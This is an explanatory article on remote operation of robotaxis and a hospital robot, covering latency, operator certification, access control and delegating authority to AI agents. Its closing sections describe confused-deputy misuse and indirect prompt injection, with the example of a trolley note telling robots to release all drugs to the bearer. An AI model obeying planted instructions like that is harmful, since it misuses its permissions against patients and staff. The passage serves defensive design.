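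Even at 8 mph, the speed at which a remotely driven Tesla hit the fence in Austin, a car travels 5.4 m during 1.5 s of delay and reaction time. Whether delay contributed to that crash is unknown, and Tesla didn't tell the senator how long its delays are.

### The companies' figures

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked all seven companies for their average and worst-case latency. The averages below are one-way, and the worst cases appear to be as well.

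| Company | Average, one-way | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, operators in the US | 150 ms | No figure in the report |
| Waymo, operators overseas | 250 ms | No figure in the report |
| Nuro | 200 ms | No figure in the report |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to operator, 80 ms back | No figure in the report |
| Zoox | No figure in the report | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not provided | Not provided |

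One-way figures make the delay look short. Motional's delays in the two directions add up to 380 ms, and Waymo's overseas operators would have a round-trip delay of about 500 ms if both directions are equally slow. The companies may also have measured different things, since a figure for the network alone leaves out the time needed to compress and display video.

Waymo argued that the distance to its operators matters less than the quality of the network. The senator's staff replied that Waymo's overseas latency is two-thirds higher than its domestic latency. This comparison doesn't separate distance from network quality, but the effect of distance can be roughly estimated. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so it takes about 60 ms to cover the roughly 12,000 km between the Philippines and the western United States. Distance alone could explain more than half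 of the 100 ms difference between overseas and domestic latency, and better equipment won't remove that part.

### Is 300 milliseconds dangerous?

The senator's report states that research suggests a latency of only 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. It cites *Teleoperation* (Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues, 2019), a study in which 28 people drove in a simulator with different delays. According to the summary in *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026), a delay of 150 ms made no significant difference compared with none. A delay of 300 ms clearly worsened driving in difficult tasks such as steering between pylons, but was often tolerable in simple or slow ones.

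The study supports a narrower claim than the report makes. It found worse driving in a simulator, which is a reason for caution, but it didn't find a threshold at which driving becomes dangerous. Neumeier's slides from three months earlier list 300 ms as a tolerable latency based on a user study, although they set the maximum at 250 ms. The senator's staff also place the figure beside one-way averages from companies that mostly don't drive remotely.

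The stated delay in a simulator experiment may also differ from the delay that participants experienced. In a study with 25 people, Trautmannsheimer and colleagues added 100 or 300 ms to the connection. They measured their equipment and found that it already had a delay of about 413 ms, so the total delay in the "300 ms" condition was about 700 ms.

Participants in that study dealt with construction sites, rolling obstacles and pedestrians. Longer delays and poorer video each made the work more demanding and driving modestly worse. With the longer delay and video at 2,000 kbit/s, average speed was equivalent, within 2 km/h, to that in the best condition. With video at 500 kbit/s, the researchers could not show this equivalence.

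At 50 km/h, an extra 300 ms of delay means the car travels another 4 m before it responds, so a driver who keeps the same speed has less safety margin. The result suggests that operators may not slow down enough on their own when the connection gets worse, which is a reason to have the system tell them to slow down or slow the car automatically.

### Why delay matters less for advice

The companies reasonably reply that their operators mostly give advice. If the car does its own braking, a slow connection doesn't lengthen its stopping distance. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi wouldn't act on outdated guidance that "conflicts with reality". The senator's staff acknowledge that no research or federal standard has identified a latency at which remote assistance becomes dangerous.

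Delay still matters when the situation can change before the operator's answer reaches the car. An operator can take five seconds to identify an empty bag, because the bag won't become something else in that time. But a report that no children are boarding a bus may be wrong after one second, and the car may have no way to check it. It therefore makes sense to limit the speed of remote driving and to set a time after which advice expires, with less time for facts that change quickly. That time should be counted from when the camera took the picture, because the operator may already be looking at an old scene.

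### Germany's trial

Germany regulates the relation between delay and speed in remote driving through the Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025). The ordinance came into force on 1 December 2025 and expires at the end of 30 November 2030. It treats the remote driver as the vehicle's legal driver. The November 2024 draft, the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *Road Traffic Remote Control Regulation* (2024), describes the ordinance as a temporary trial whose findings should inform later law.

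The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, needs the Federal Motor Transport Authority to license each vehicle and an authority of the federal state to approve the operating area. In the application, the keeper must mark every stretch of road and show level crossings, schools, hospitals, known danger spots and mobile coverage with the available bandwidth. The state authority must examine places with doubtful reception, such as tunnels and narrow streets between tall buildings. It must also check under real conditions that the vehicle can reach its minimal risk condition. If the keeper has the vehicle driven remotely on public roads outside the approved area, the state authority must withdraw its approval.

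Within the area, the car must limit its speed to 80 km/h. The delay from camera to screen plus the delay from the controls to the car's actuators may add up to 0.2 s. Above that, the system has to calculate a lower speed at which the car travels no further during the delay than it would have in 0.2 s at the original speed. If *L* is the measured sum in seconds,

new speed = old speed × 0.2 / L

With a delay of 0.25 s, a car doing 80 km/h has to slow to 64 km/h, and a car doing 50 km/h has to slow to 40 km/h. With Motional's delay of 0.38 s, a car doing 80 km/h would have to slow to 42 km/h, though this is only an illustration because Motional doesn't drive its cars remotely.

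If the delay is still above 0.2 s when the car reaches the lower speed, the system repeats the calculation from there. Under a literal reading of the rule, a constant delay of 0.25 s brings the car from 80 km/h to 64, then to 51, then to 41, and so on. The ordinance doesn't set a delay at which the car must stop, but these repeated reductions nearly stop it if the connection doesn't recover.

The rule is much stricter than stopping distance alone would require. With a reaction time of 1 s and braking at 6 m/s², slowing from 80 to 79 km/h would make up for the extra 0.05 s of delay. The stricter formula makes more sense for steering, since a car can drift out of its lane during a delay even when no one needs to brake. It also leaves room for slow reactions and wet roads. The rule's weakness is that the system only displays the lower speed and warns the operator, who then has to slow the car.

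If the car loses a connection it needs, or if a system relevant to driving fails, it must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself without endangering others. At the edge of the operating area, either the car or the operator may stop it. Remote driving may then resume only once somebody has found and removed the cause. The ordinance allows the car to stop with simpler functions than the law requires for highly automated driving. Brettin and colleagues would probably want more, since they doubt that such functions can handle a stop without a supervising driver.

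The keeper must also maintain the whole system, have the cameras, audio and warning lights checked every day before driving starts, and have the vehicle inspected every six months. It must ensure that an operator drives only one vehicle at a time and carries no dangerous goods. Both the operator and the control station must be in Germany. The keeper must also commission independent research into the effects on traffic and on operators, and submit interim reports each year and a final report 36 months after registering the vehicle. Keepers that register vehicles late in the trial will therefore submit their final reports after the ordinance has expired, unless the government extends it.

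Switzerland's ordinance on automated driving, in force since 1 March 2025, allows driverless vehicles on officially approved routes while an operator in a control centre monitors them. Both Switzerland and Germany restrict their vehicles to approved places, but the Swiss vehicles drive themselves, while the German ones depend on a person driving them over a remote connection.

### Four zones for the hospital robot

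The hospital can use the same ideas without an application that has road maps. It divides the building into four zones. The corridor outside the MRI scanner isn't in any of them, so under default denial the robot may not enter it.

| Zone | Speed cap | If the connection is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Service tunnels | 1.2 m/s | The robot finishes its trip if the rest lies in the tunnels. Otherwise it waits in the nearest marked bay |
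| Public corridors | 0.8 m/s | It drives to the nearest bay and waits |
| Wards | 0.5 m/s | It stops beside the wall, clear of doors and beds |
| Lifts and fire doors | 0.3 m/s | It gets clear of the lift or door first, then stops |

These caps apply to all movement, but an operator driving the robot through a tunnel is still limited to the 0.3 m/s in the command list.

A robot that is out of contact can't receive the operator's Stop command. Because the hospital wanted Stop to be available at all times, the robot needs a stop button that people on site can press.

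The robot has to slow to the new speed before it enters a slower zone. Slowing from *v₁* to *v₂* at a rate *a* takes a distance of (v₁² − v₂²)/2a. If the robot approaches a fire door along a tunnel at 1.2 m/s and brakes gently at 0.5 m/s², it needs 1.35 m to slow to 0.3 m/s. Its estimate of its own position may be wrong by half a metre, so it starts to brake 1.85 m before the door. When it leaves the slower zone, it speeds up only after its whole length is out.

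The permitted commands may change at the boundary too. Suppose an operator suggests an acceptable path from a corridor into a ward, but the ward closes to robots for the night before the robot arrives. The robot checks the path when it accepts the suggestion and again at each boundary. If the second check fails, it waits outside, out of the way, and asks the operator for a new plan.

The command list allows Drive only with a "good connection", which the hospital can now define. At 0.3 m/s, with a round-trip delay of 0.5 s and a reaction time of 1 s, the robot moves 0.45 m before it starts to brake. The hospital decides that this is far enough. The speed limit for a round-trip delay of *T* seconds is then

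v = 0.45 / (1 + T)

or 0.3 m/s, whichever is lower. Drive becomes available once the delay has stayed at or below 0.5 s for ten seconds. If the delay rises to 0.8 s while the operator is driving, the robot reduces its own limit to 0.25 m/s. Above 1 s, it ends direct control and stops. The operator can still answer questions and approve plans, because those commands tolerate a slower connection.

A robot shouldn't stop halfway through a fire door when its connection becomes too slow for the operator to drive it, because it could keep the door from closing during a fire. The hospital therefore lets an operator drive the robot into a lift or a fire door only if the robot's own software has already found a way out that it can follow without help. If there is a bed on the far side and the software can't find a way past it, the robot waits in the corridor until somebody moves the bed.

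## Matching permissions to the operator

In the hospital robot's formula, R contains the commands a particular operator has the right to issue. R can change while the robot stands still, when a different operator picks up its request. At Waymo, an operator returns to a pool after each short exchange and takes a request from another car. Operators therefore need rights over many machines during a shift, but only briefly over each.

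### Four checks

To work out R, the system has to establish who the operator is, what they are certified to do, whether they are fit to work now, and which machine the scheduling software has assigned to them.

A password shows only that someone knows it. Waymo and Tesla also require a physical device, such as a security key. Waymo's operators can work only on company computers that identify themselves cryptographically, so a thief with the password and the key should still be unable to log in from another computer. At May Mobility, the vehicle and the software that contacts it must each present a valid certificate. These checks don't prove that the person at the desk is still the one who logged in, so the station should lock whenever the operator gets up.

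Certification records that an operator has passed the test for a particular type of task. Two people with the same job title may hold different certificates. According to May Mobility's letter, trainees first pass tests of policy knowledge and simulator work, then handle live vehicles on private roads, and finally work on public roads under supervision. Motional's training takes about 60 days.

Fitness can change within an hour and is the hardest of the four to measure. Before every shift, May Mobility's operators answer questions about whether they are rested and sober, and a manager assesses them. Waymo gives 45% of its operators a random drug and alcohol test every three months. If each quarter's selection is independent, about 9% of operators (0.55⁴) will go a year without a test. Random tests may deter people from drinking, but they can't show that the person who has just logged in is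 sober.

The companies also manage operator fatigue differently. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Aurora uses 12-hour shifts, trains operators about fatigue, and lets them report tiredness without punishment. Tesla has software that is supposed to detect inattentive operators. None of them gave the senator figures on how well its approach works.

Assigning connections limits which vehicles even a certified and sober operator can reach. According to Tesla's letter, operators can connect to a vehicle only when internal software assigns them the connection. Without such a rule, an operator could look up an ex-husband's ride and watch where he gets out. Whoever can change the assignments controls which vehicles operators can reach, so that software needs protection too.

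The hospital can write the result as

R = (K ∩ F ∩ J) ∪ {Stop}

where K contains the commands that the operator's current certificates cover, F those the operator is fit to give, and J those the assigned job requires. An operator who has lost her voice, for example, can still answer the robot's questions, so F excludes only Talk. Stop stays available to everybody who is logged in. Someone who fails the identity check isn't logged in and has no rights at all.

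The system has to recalculate R whenever K, F or J changes, and not only when the operator logs in.

### Roles, attributes and capabilities

Computer security offers several ways to store and check operators' permissions. The oldest is to list them separately for each person, which quickly becomes unmanageable. With 200 operators and ten commands, somebody has to make 2,000 yes-or-no decisions and keep them up to date.

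Role-based access control attaches permissions to roles and assigns roles to people. With four roles and ten commands, an administrator makes 40 permission decisions and then assigns a role to each of the 200 operators. A manager can read the whole scheme on one page, and nobody has to edit it when a robot passes from one operator to the next. But roles don't account for what an operator is doing at the moment. If "certified operator" includes opening doors, then every certified operator can open doors on every robot all day, even while on a break. Roles also multiply when certificates vary. Ten independent certificates allow 1,024 combinations, and an administrator who creates a role for each will soon lose track of them.

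Attribute-based access control decides each request from current facts about the operator, the machine and the surroundings. A rule might allow an operator to drive robot 12 if she holds a current driving certificate, has passed today's fitness check and has robot 12 assigned to her. This suits operators who rotate every few seconds, because their rights end when their assignments do. But outdated records can lead to wrong decisions. If the training department uploads its records every night, a certificate withdrawn in the morning will look valid until that night's upload. Finding out who can open the medicine drawer is also harder, because that depends on who is on shift and what they are doing.

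In capability-based access control, the operator's software holds a digital pass that lists what its holder may do. The hospital's pass could name the robot, the permitted commands, a session number and an expiry time. Checks are fast because the robot can confirm that the pass is genuine without contacting a central server, and each pass can grant narrow permissions. However, a pass remains valid even after its issuer decides to withdraw it. Anyone who copies it may also be able to use it, unless the robot accepts it only from the operator's own workstation.

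Short expiry times limit how far a machine can move after its operator loses the right to drive. If a pass lasts 30 seconds and the server can't cancel it, the operator can still move the hospital robot 9 m at 0.3 m/s. A car at Tesla's limit of 10 mph would travel 134 m in the same time. With five-second passes the distances fall to 1.5 m and 22 m, but the software has to renew passes constantly, and a brief network fault will interrupt the work.

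These methods can be combined, and probably should be for a rotating workforce. The hospital uses roles to set an upper limit on what each class of operator may do. When a robot sends a help request, the software checks the operator's certificates, fitness and assignment, then issues a short-lived pass for that session only.

### How Waymo certifies its operators

Waymo's letter contains the most detailed scheme that any of the seven companies disclosed. Applicants need five years of clean driving history and must pass a criminal background check, a drug test, and tests of colour vision and spatial recognition. Training includes lectures, observation of working operators, simulations that replay recorded events, and supervised time on the live tools. An instructor evaluates trainees at each level, and they must pass a certification test for each type of request before they handle it live.

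When a car requests help, the software matches it only with an available operator who is certified for that type of request. Each operator's account also gives access only to the features they are certified to use, so if the software sends a collision to someone certified only to check whether a car is clean, that person shouldn't have the tools to deal with it. Operators can't access the systems that enforce certification, so they can't expand their own permissions. But somebody at Waymo must be able to change those systems, and a sensible rule would require a second person to approve each change.

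Waymo reserves complex emergencies for the Event Response Team, the US-based group that also has the 2 mph tool. Its members are Waymo's most senior operators, whose work includes talking to passengers, collecting data for regulators and arranging towing.

Operators lose their certification instantly after a mistake and need remedial training before they return to live work. All operators must recertify every six months. Tired operators can log out, and the system immediately removes them from the pool.

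Instant decertification works only if somebody notices the mistake. Waymo's quality reviewers check a sample of exchanges, and the letter doesn't give the sample's size. If they looked at 2% of exchanges, an operator who made ten mistakes would have an 82% chance of having none of them reviewed. The rule may also discourage people from reporting their own errors. Similarly, Tesla takes an operator off duty for coaching when an audit finds a gap in their knowledge. May Mobility starts with a simulation of the event and a private conversation, and dismisses operators only if the problem is severe or persists.

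Waymo also measures how quickly its operators answer. That is understandable with so large a fleet, but it could push operators to guess when they are unsure. A "cannot tell" answer, like the one on the hospital's command list, should therefore not count against the operator who gives it.

### The dispute over operators in the Philippines

At a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, confirmed that some of the company's operators work in the Philippines. The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026) reports that Senator Markey called this a safety issue and objected to companies automating driving jobs while relying on cheaper labour abroad. Two weeks later, Waymo disclosed that about half its operators were in the Philippines.

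Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with operators overseas. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that a foreign driving licence is no substitute for an American one, because the rules of the road almost certainly differ. It also objects to the longer delays and warns that overseas centres may be subject to foreign law instead of American rules on cybersecurity and data protection. On 31 March, Markey (2026) asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate the whole industry's remote assistance, although he accepted that such assistance might be an important safeguard. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that he is also working on legislation.

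Waymo replies that the operators in the Philippines give advice and never drive. They hold Philippine licences, which the company continuously verifies, and need upper-intermediate English. They have clean driving records, pass drug tests and learn the road rules where the cars operate. Outside contractors and Waymo staff supervise them. Waymo says in its blog post that all its operators must hold driving licences, but doesn't mention that about half of those licences are Philippine.

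A driving licence is limited evidence that a remote operator is qualified. A Michigan licence doesn't show that its holder has studied Texas traffic law, so Waymo's American operators need local training too. A driving test also doesn't measure how well someone can identify an object in a camera image. According to a footnote by the senator's staff, a few of Motional's operators can't get a licence because of a physical disability, but they may still know the rules well. An exam on the traffic law of each city where the cars run would test this knowledge directly, and operators could take it wherever they live.

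The legal argument is stronger. After a serious crash, American investigators may find it harder to question a contractor's employee in another country or to obtain records there, and training doesn't remove that difficulty. The German ordinance avoids it by requiring remote driving to be done from within Germany.

Waymo could help decide the safety question by publishing the share of requests each centre answers wrongly, comparing the same type of request in similar cities at similar hours. Without that matching, the comparison would mislead, because the American centres also handle the hardest cases. If American operators answered one request in 1,000 wrongly and overseas operators answered two, reviewers would have to score about 23,500 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

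A test with recorded events would be cheaper, and Waymo already replays such events in training. Reviewers could choose difficult scenes and establish the correct answer to each once. Operators from both countries could then answer them under the same time limit and with their usual delay. If the error rates were 5% and 10%, about 430 answers from each group would be enough to detect the difference. The results could also show whether an American licence makes a difference among people with the same training. They wouldn't show where the jobs should go or how secure each centre is against cyberattack, which an outside team would have to test by trying to break in.

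### California's rules

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for automated vehicles on 28 April 2026 and announced them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the original proposal would have required a state permit for both remote drivers and remote assistants. The final version requires one only for remote drivers. After industry comments, the department also aligned its definitions of the two jobs with SAE's, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026).

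The requirements below come from the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the part of its rules that governs tests on public roads. A separate article covers commercial deployment.

| Requirement | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| State permit | Yes, after the company has given the DMV the person's name and licence details | No |
| Driving licence | Valid, and held for the previous three years | Valid |
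| Driving record | At most one violation point, no at-fault crash with injuries, and no conviction or licence suspension for driving under the influence in ten years | No separate requirement |
| Notice of changes to the driving record | The company must enrol the driver in a state programme that sends it | No separate requirement |
| Certification | For each type of driving task | For each type of request |

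Companies may assign a request only to an assistant with the right certificate. They must keep a continuous record of every assistant's certificates, licence number and licensing jurisdiction. If an assistant no longer meets the requirements, the company must remove them immediately and verify their eligibility before they return. It must also send the DMV a revised course outline within ten business days of any material change to the training.

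A company therefore no longer needs the state to approve each remote assistant by name. In March, shortly before the rules became final, Nuro told the senator that the DMV reviewed its California-based assistants and added them to the company's permits. Now a company's own records have to show who is qualified. This saves paperwork in a job with high turnover but removes an outside check. It also gives companies a reason to describe borderline work as assistance.

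The text requires a "valid driver's license" but doesn't say it must be American, and its requirement to record the issuing jurisdiction suggests that licences from elsewhere can qualify. A Philippine licence may therefore be enough. Motional's unlicensed operators couldn't assist a car being tested in California, however well they did in training.

California also sets a minimum for what operators can do. Every remote driver and assistant must be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop, keep it there, immobilise it and help emergency officials to move it. A company might withhold some of these commands from beginners to follow least privilege, but then it can't let those beginners handle live requests.

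The DMV can now punish violations without suspending or revoking a company's permit. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) notes that these were previously the DMV's only options, and that it may now also shrink the company's fleet, shorten its hours or require a person in the car. A regulator that can impose proportionate penalties is more likely to act on a training failure before somebody gets hurt.

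### The hospital robot's permission table

The hospital divides the people who work with its robots into four classes. Trainees have passed the basic course and take live requests while an instructor watches. Certified operators do the ordinary work. An incident responder is on duty at all hours to deal with collisions and stuck robots. Maintenance engineers look after the machines.

| Command | Trainee | Certified operator | Incident responder | Maintenance engineer |
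|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2. Approve plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3. Suggest path | Up to 5 m | Up to 10 m | Up to 10 m | No |
| 4. Change destination | Yes | Yes | Yes | To the workshop only |
| 5. Talk | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6. Open door | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7. Unlock drawer | No | Yes | No | In the workshop, if the drawer is empty |
| 8. Nudge | Up to 0.1 m/s | Up to 0.2 m/s | Up to 0.2 m/s | Up to 0.1 m/s, in the workshop |
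| 9. Drive | No | No | Yes | No |
| 10. Stop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These are upper limits. A certified operator whose drawer certificate has expired can't unlock the drawer, even though her class allows it. The preconditions on the command list also apply.

The incident responder may drive the robot but not unlock the drawer, while the certified operator may unlock the drawer but not drive. The hospital separated these permissions because of the morphine. Anyone who wants to steer the robot somewhere quiet and open it must get a colleague's help as well as get around the preconditions. Since a responder is always on duty, the hospital also drops its plan to let every operator drive during a fire alarm.

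The engineers get few commands because they can walk up to the robot. Remote software installation isn't on the command list, so no class can have it.

The same reasoning applies to what people can see. Motional's operators have no access to the cameras or microphones inside the car. At the hospital, operators see a robot's camera images only while they are assigned to it, and engineers get temperatures and error codes but no live view of the wards. An AI that suggests answers on the operator's screen has its own account, separate from the operator's.

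### A handover in mid-task

Suppose the incident responder is driving a robot around a broken linen trolley in a public corridor. Fifty seconds in, another robot knocks over a visitor two floors up. The responder has to deal with that, and only a trainee is free to take over the first robot.

If the software moved the open session to the trainee's screen, he would receive a robot in direct mode. The responder therefore releases the controls first, and the robot brakes to a standstill within about 9 cm. The robot then cancels session 481. The server waits for this before issuing the trainee a pass for session 482, because otherwise two people could command the robot at once. If a steering command from the responder arrives late, the robot ignores it because it still carries the number 481.

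The trainee has eight commands to the responder's nine, and he is limited to shorter paths and slower nudges. He can talk to the people in the corridor, suggest a short path or stop the robot, but he can't drive it the rest of the way. The screen shows that driving needs a responder. The robot stays in the queue for one, whereas a scheduler that checked only for a free operator would treat the problem as solved.

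The limits on repetition have to count all operators' commands to the robot together. The command list allows three nudges in ten minutes, or 1.5 m. If the count restarted with each operator, the responder and the trainee could move the robot 3 m between them, and a third person could add another 1.5 m. Similarly, the two-minute limit on driving allows 36 m at 0.3 m/s, but if the time restarted with each operator, a second responder could drive another 36 m.

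The hospital also needs a rule for commands that are unfinished when the operator changes. Suppose the responder had suggested a 10 m path instead of driving, and the robot is 4 m along it when she leaves. The trainee is not allowed to suggest a path that long. The hospital lets the robot continue, because the responder had the right to send the command and the robot checks for obstacles itself. If something blocks the way, the rest of the path lapses and the trainee has to suggest a new one within his own limit.

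The hospital applies a stricter rule if the first operator leaves because she is unfit. If a supervisor finds her drunk at her desk, for example, her unfinished commands are suspect regardless of her qualifications. The robot then stops following its path and waits beside the wall, clear of doors, until somebody else has looked at the scene.

### Shared accounts, expired certificates and growing roles

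These arrangements usually fail because people find them inconvenient to follow. Suppose it takes 40 seconds to log in at the hospital's control office and ten seconds to answer a typical request. The night shift soon leaves one account open for everyone. They use the responder's account because somebody has to be able to drive, so a trainee who sits down at the desk can drive too. If someone makes a mistake, the supervisor probably won't withdraw that person's rights, because doing so would lock out the whole shift.

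To detect shared accounts, the software can look for an account in use at two stations at once or active 20 hours a day. Operators will eventually ignore a ban on sharing if logging in remains slow, so the hospital would do better to let them log in within two seconds using a badge and a security key, and to lock the station when they remove the badge.

Expired certificates stay in use for more bureaucratic reasons. With 200 operators who must recertify every six months, the hospital needs to test about eight people a week. If the training room closes for three weeks in August, about 23 certificates expire. A manager who can't staff the night shift may extend them all until the end of September, and next year the extension becomes routine. The permission software may also read an outdated copy of the training database, with the wrong expiry date. The hospital can schedule each test a month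 early, so that certificates don't expire during a short closure, and have the software check the date in the training database itself whenever it issues a pass.

An operator can also become ineligible while all their certificates are still valid. According to the California State Assembly's overview, the DMV suspended the permit of Pony.AI, a self-driving car company, apparently because it had let people with safety violations work as test drivers. Those drivers sat in the cars, but a remote operator's driving record can deteriorate in the same way. California's notices about remote drivers help companies notice this, but companies have to check remote assistants' records themselves.

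People can accumulate roles when they change jobs. For example, when a certified operator becomes an incident responder, the administrator may add the new role without removing the old one. The operator can then both drive the robot and unlock its drawer, a combination the hospital deliberately gave to nobody. She won't complain, because everything she tries works, so the mistake can go unnoticed as easily as a forgotten prohibition.

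May Mobility reviews its staff's access regularly. A review achieves little if a manager receives 200 names and ticks every box. The hospital's software can instead compare each person's rights with the column for their current job and show the manager only the differences. For the promoted operator, the manager sees one line, "Unlock drawer". The old role stays suspended until somebody gives a reason to keep it.

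## Limiting an AI that acts for several people

The hospital's permission table was designed for a person picking each command. Suppose the hospital adds a language model to its robots, so that anyone on a ward can say what they want and the AI works out the steps. If a nurse says "get this sample to the lab before noon", the AI changes the robot's destination, opens two doors and speaks briefly to the lab's receptionist, though the nurse hasn't issued any of the ten commands herself.

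*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) explains why permissions are harder to set for an agent, a program in which a language model uses tools to get something done. A person states a goal and the agent picks the operations as it learns more, but two ways of reaching the same goal may need different permissions. In the paper's example, an assistant that prepares a report from approved records can process them itself or send them to an outside service. Sending them discloses them to another company. The finished report may look the same either way, so a good result doesn't prove that the agent stayed within its permissions.

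### The confused deputy

The hospital also adds an eleventh command, Collect. When the robot identifies itself at the pharmacy, a dispensing drawer opens and tips a packet into the robot's cabinet.

A volunteer on ward 6 asks the robot for a strong painkiller for a patient who is crying. Only a nurse may fetch that drug. The AI treats the request as an ordinary errand, and the pharmacy's drawer opens because it recognises the robot, which collects medicine for nurses all day. Back on the ward, the volunteer shows her badge and the robot unlocks, because the command list requires a staff badge for this step and the hospital gives volunteers the same badges as everyone else.

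The robot used its own authority for a person who had none, and nobody had to steal a password. Security engineers call a program that does this a confused deputy. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

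Hardy argues that checking file names wouldn't have solved this, because some users had good reasons to write to that directory and it held sensitive files besides the bills. The programmers then let the compiler specify which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, the digital passes described earlier. The user hands over a pass that both identifies the output file and permits writing to it. The compiler uses that pass for the debugging output and a separate one for its statistics, so it can't apply its own authority to a file the user chose.

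### Why the AI gets only the overlap

Let *M* contain the commands the hospital lets the AI carry out, and *Q* the commands the requester is entitled to have carried out. If the AI takes a step outside *Q*, the requester gets something through the robot that the hospital would otherwise refuse her. If it takes a step outside *M*, the AI gains a power that the hospital withheld from it. Ruling out both leaves

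M ∩ Q

The robot may carry the painkiller, but the volunteer may not collect it, so it is in *M* but not in *Q*. A pharmacist may collect drugs for a clinical trial, but if the hospital wants a person to carry them, they are in *Q* but not in *M*, and the robot should refuse the pharmacist too. Stop is always in both sets, so anybody on the ward can tell the robot to stop.

*Q* has to describe what people may ask for, which can be more than they may do themselves. The volunteer has no key to the linen store, but she may ask the robot for clean sheets. If *Q* listed only the doors she can open herself, the robot could not bring them to her.

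Some steps, such as driving to the charger, serve no requester. The robot can take these on its own authority, as long as no one's request determines the target. Tymshare's compiler needed its own authority to write the statistics, but it did damage when it used that authority to write to a file that a user had named.

The AI must also work out the overlap separately for each task. If it takes requests from an incident responder and a certified operator and pools their rights, it may end up with

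M ∩ (Q₁ ∪ Q₂)

which can include both Drive and Unlock drawer, the two commands that the hospital keeps apart. Every step therefore needs a label that ties it to one task and one requester.

### A delegation, step by step

The overlap is still too broad for a single errand. A nurse is allowed to collect many drugs for many patients, but she has asked for one packet. She needs to delegate only the authority this errand requires, with an end date.

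*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes building delegation to AI agents on OAuth 2.0, the protocol that lets somebody give a calendar app access to their airline bookings, and OpenID Connect, which adds information about who the user is. The user logs in with an identity provider and registers the AI there. She then signs a delegation token, a digital document that refers to her identity record and the AI's. The token states what the AI may do and when the permission expires, and can include an address where others can check whether she has withdrawn it. A service that trusts the identity provider can verify all this before letting the AI in.

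For the hospital, a token might contain the following.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person | Amira Khan, nurse, ward 6 |
| AI | The planning software on robot 12 |
| Scope | Collect one packet of codeine for bed 14 and bring it to ward 6 |
| Limits | One collection, no other stops, no passing the task to another AI |
| Expiry | 14:40, or earlier if she cancels or her shift ends |

Khan shows her badge and makes the request. The AI drafts the entries, she approves them on her handset, and the robot leaves. At the pharmacy, an ordinary program in the dispensing machine checks the signature, the drug and the time, and confirms with the server that she hasn't cancelled. It opens the drawer once and marks the collection as used. On the ward, the robot unlocks only for a nurse's badge. The language model has no part in these checks, so if it mistook "codeine" for "morphine" but Khan approved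 codeine, the machine would not dispense morphine. A volunteer who says "Nurse Khan told me to ask" gets nothing until Khan approves the request herself.

If *G* contains what the token covers, then M ∩ Q ∩ G takes the place of the operator's rights in the hospital's formula whenever the AI chooses the step:

A = C ∩ D ∩ (M ∩ Q ∩ G) ∩ P

A limit shared by several errands needs more care because simultaneous requests can exceed it. Suppose ward 6 may draw ten packets a day and has drawn nine when two robots each request one at the same moment. Each request is approved because one packet is left, and the ward gets eleven. The protocol in *Provable Authority* (2026) prevents this by reserving the amount before it issues a single-use credential. If the pharmacy's reply is lost and the robot repeats its request, the used credential can't release a second packet. The protocol also checks the AI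 against the same record of authority that the organisation keeps for its human staff.

If the hospital later lets one AI pass work to another, the second should have no permissions that the first lacked. Zhou and Zhang describe signed credentials that enforce this by letting each holder remove permissions but not add them. They also warn that the second AI may keep working after the first has changed its plan, and that a queued message may outlast its approval. The pharmacy therefore checks the token when the robot arrives, even though the server checked it when the robot left.

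### When the request is vague

Khan's request was easy to turn into a token, but "Sort out bed 14 for the new patient" is harder. South and colleagues note that even a phrase like "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts, and conclude that limits written in everyday language aren't reliable enough to stand alone. They recommend limiting access to resources, such as files or databases, because an ordinary program can enforce those limits. For tasks, which are harder to list, instructions in everyday language can supplement these limits.

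An AI can still do the translation. In their example, a user says that an agent may work in a project's folders but not in the financial ones. A language model turns this into a formal rule that names the folders, and the user corrects it before it takes effect. At the hospital, the draft for bed 14 might include fresh sheets, a message to the porter and the return of the last patient's medicines to the pharmacy. Khan removes the return from the draft, because the last patient has only moved to ward 8 and still needs the medicines.

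She won't read every draft that carefully. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests for approval grant them without looking. The hospital therefore lets the AI look up whatever the requester may see for the task, and requires approval only before the AI collects something or discloses information to someone else.

While carrying out a request, the AI will also learn things that weren't in it. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may influence a decision from authority to make it. The robot can use the staff directory to find out which of two Dr Patels works on ward 6. But a note on a trolley with instructions for robots to release all drugs to the bearer shouldn't authorise anything, even if the AI finds it convincing.

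### Checking each action by program

Notes like this are a known way to attack software agents. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read, and the agent follows them using its user's permissions.

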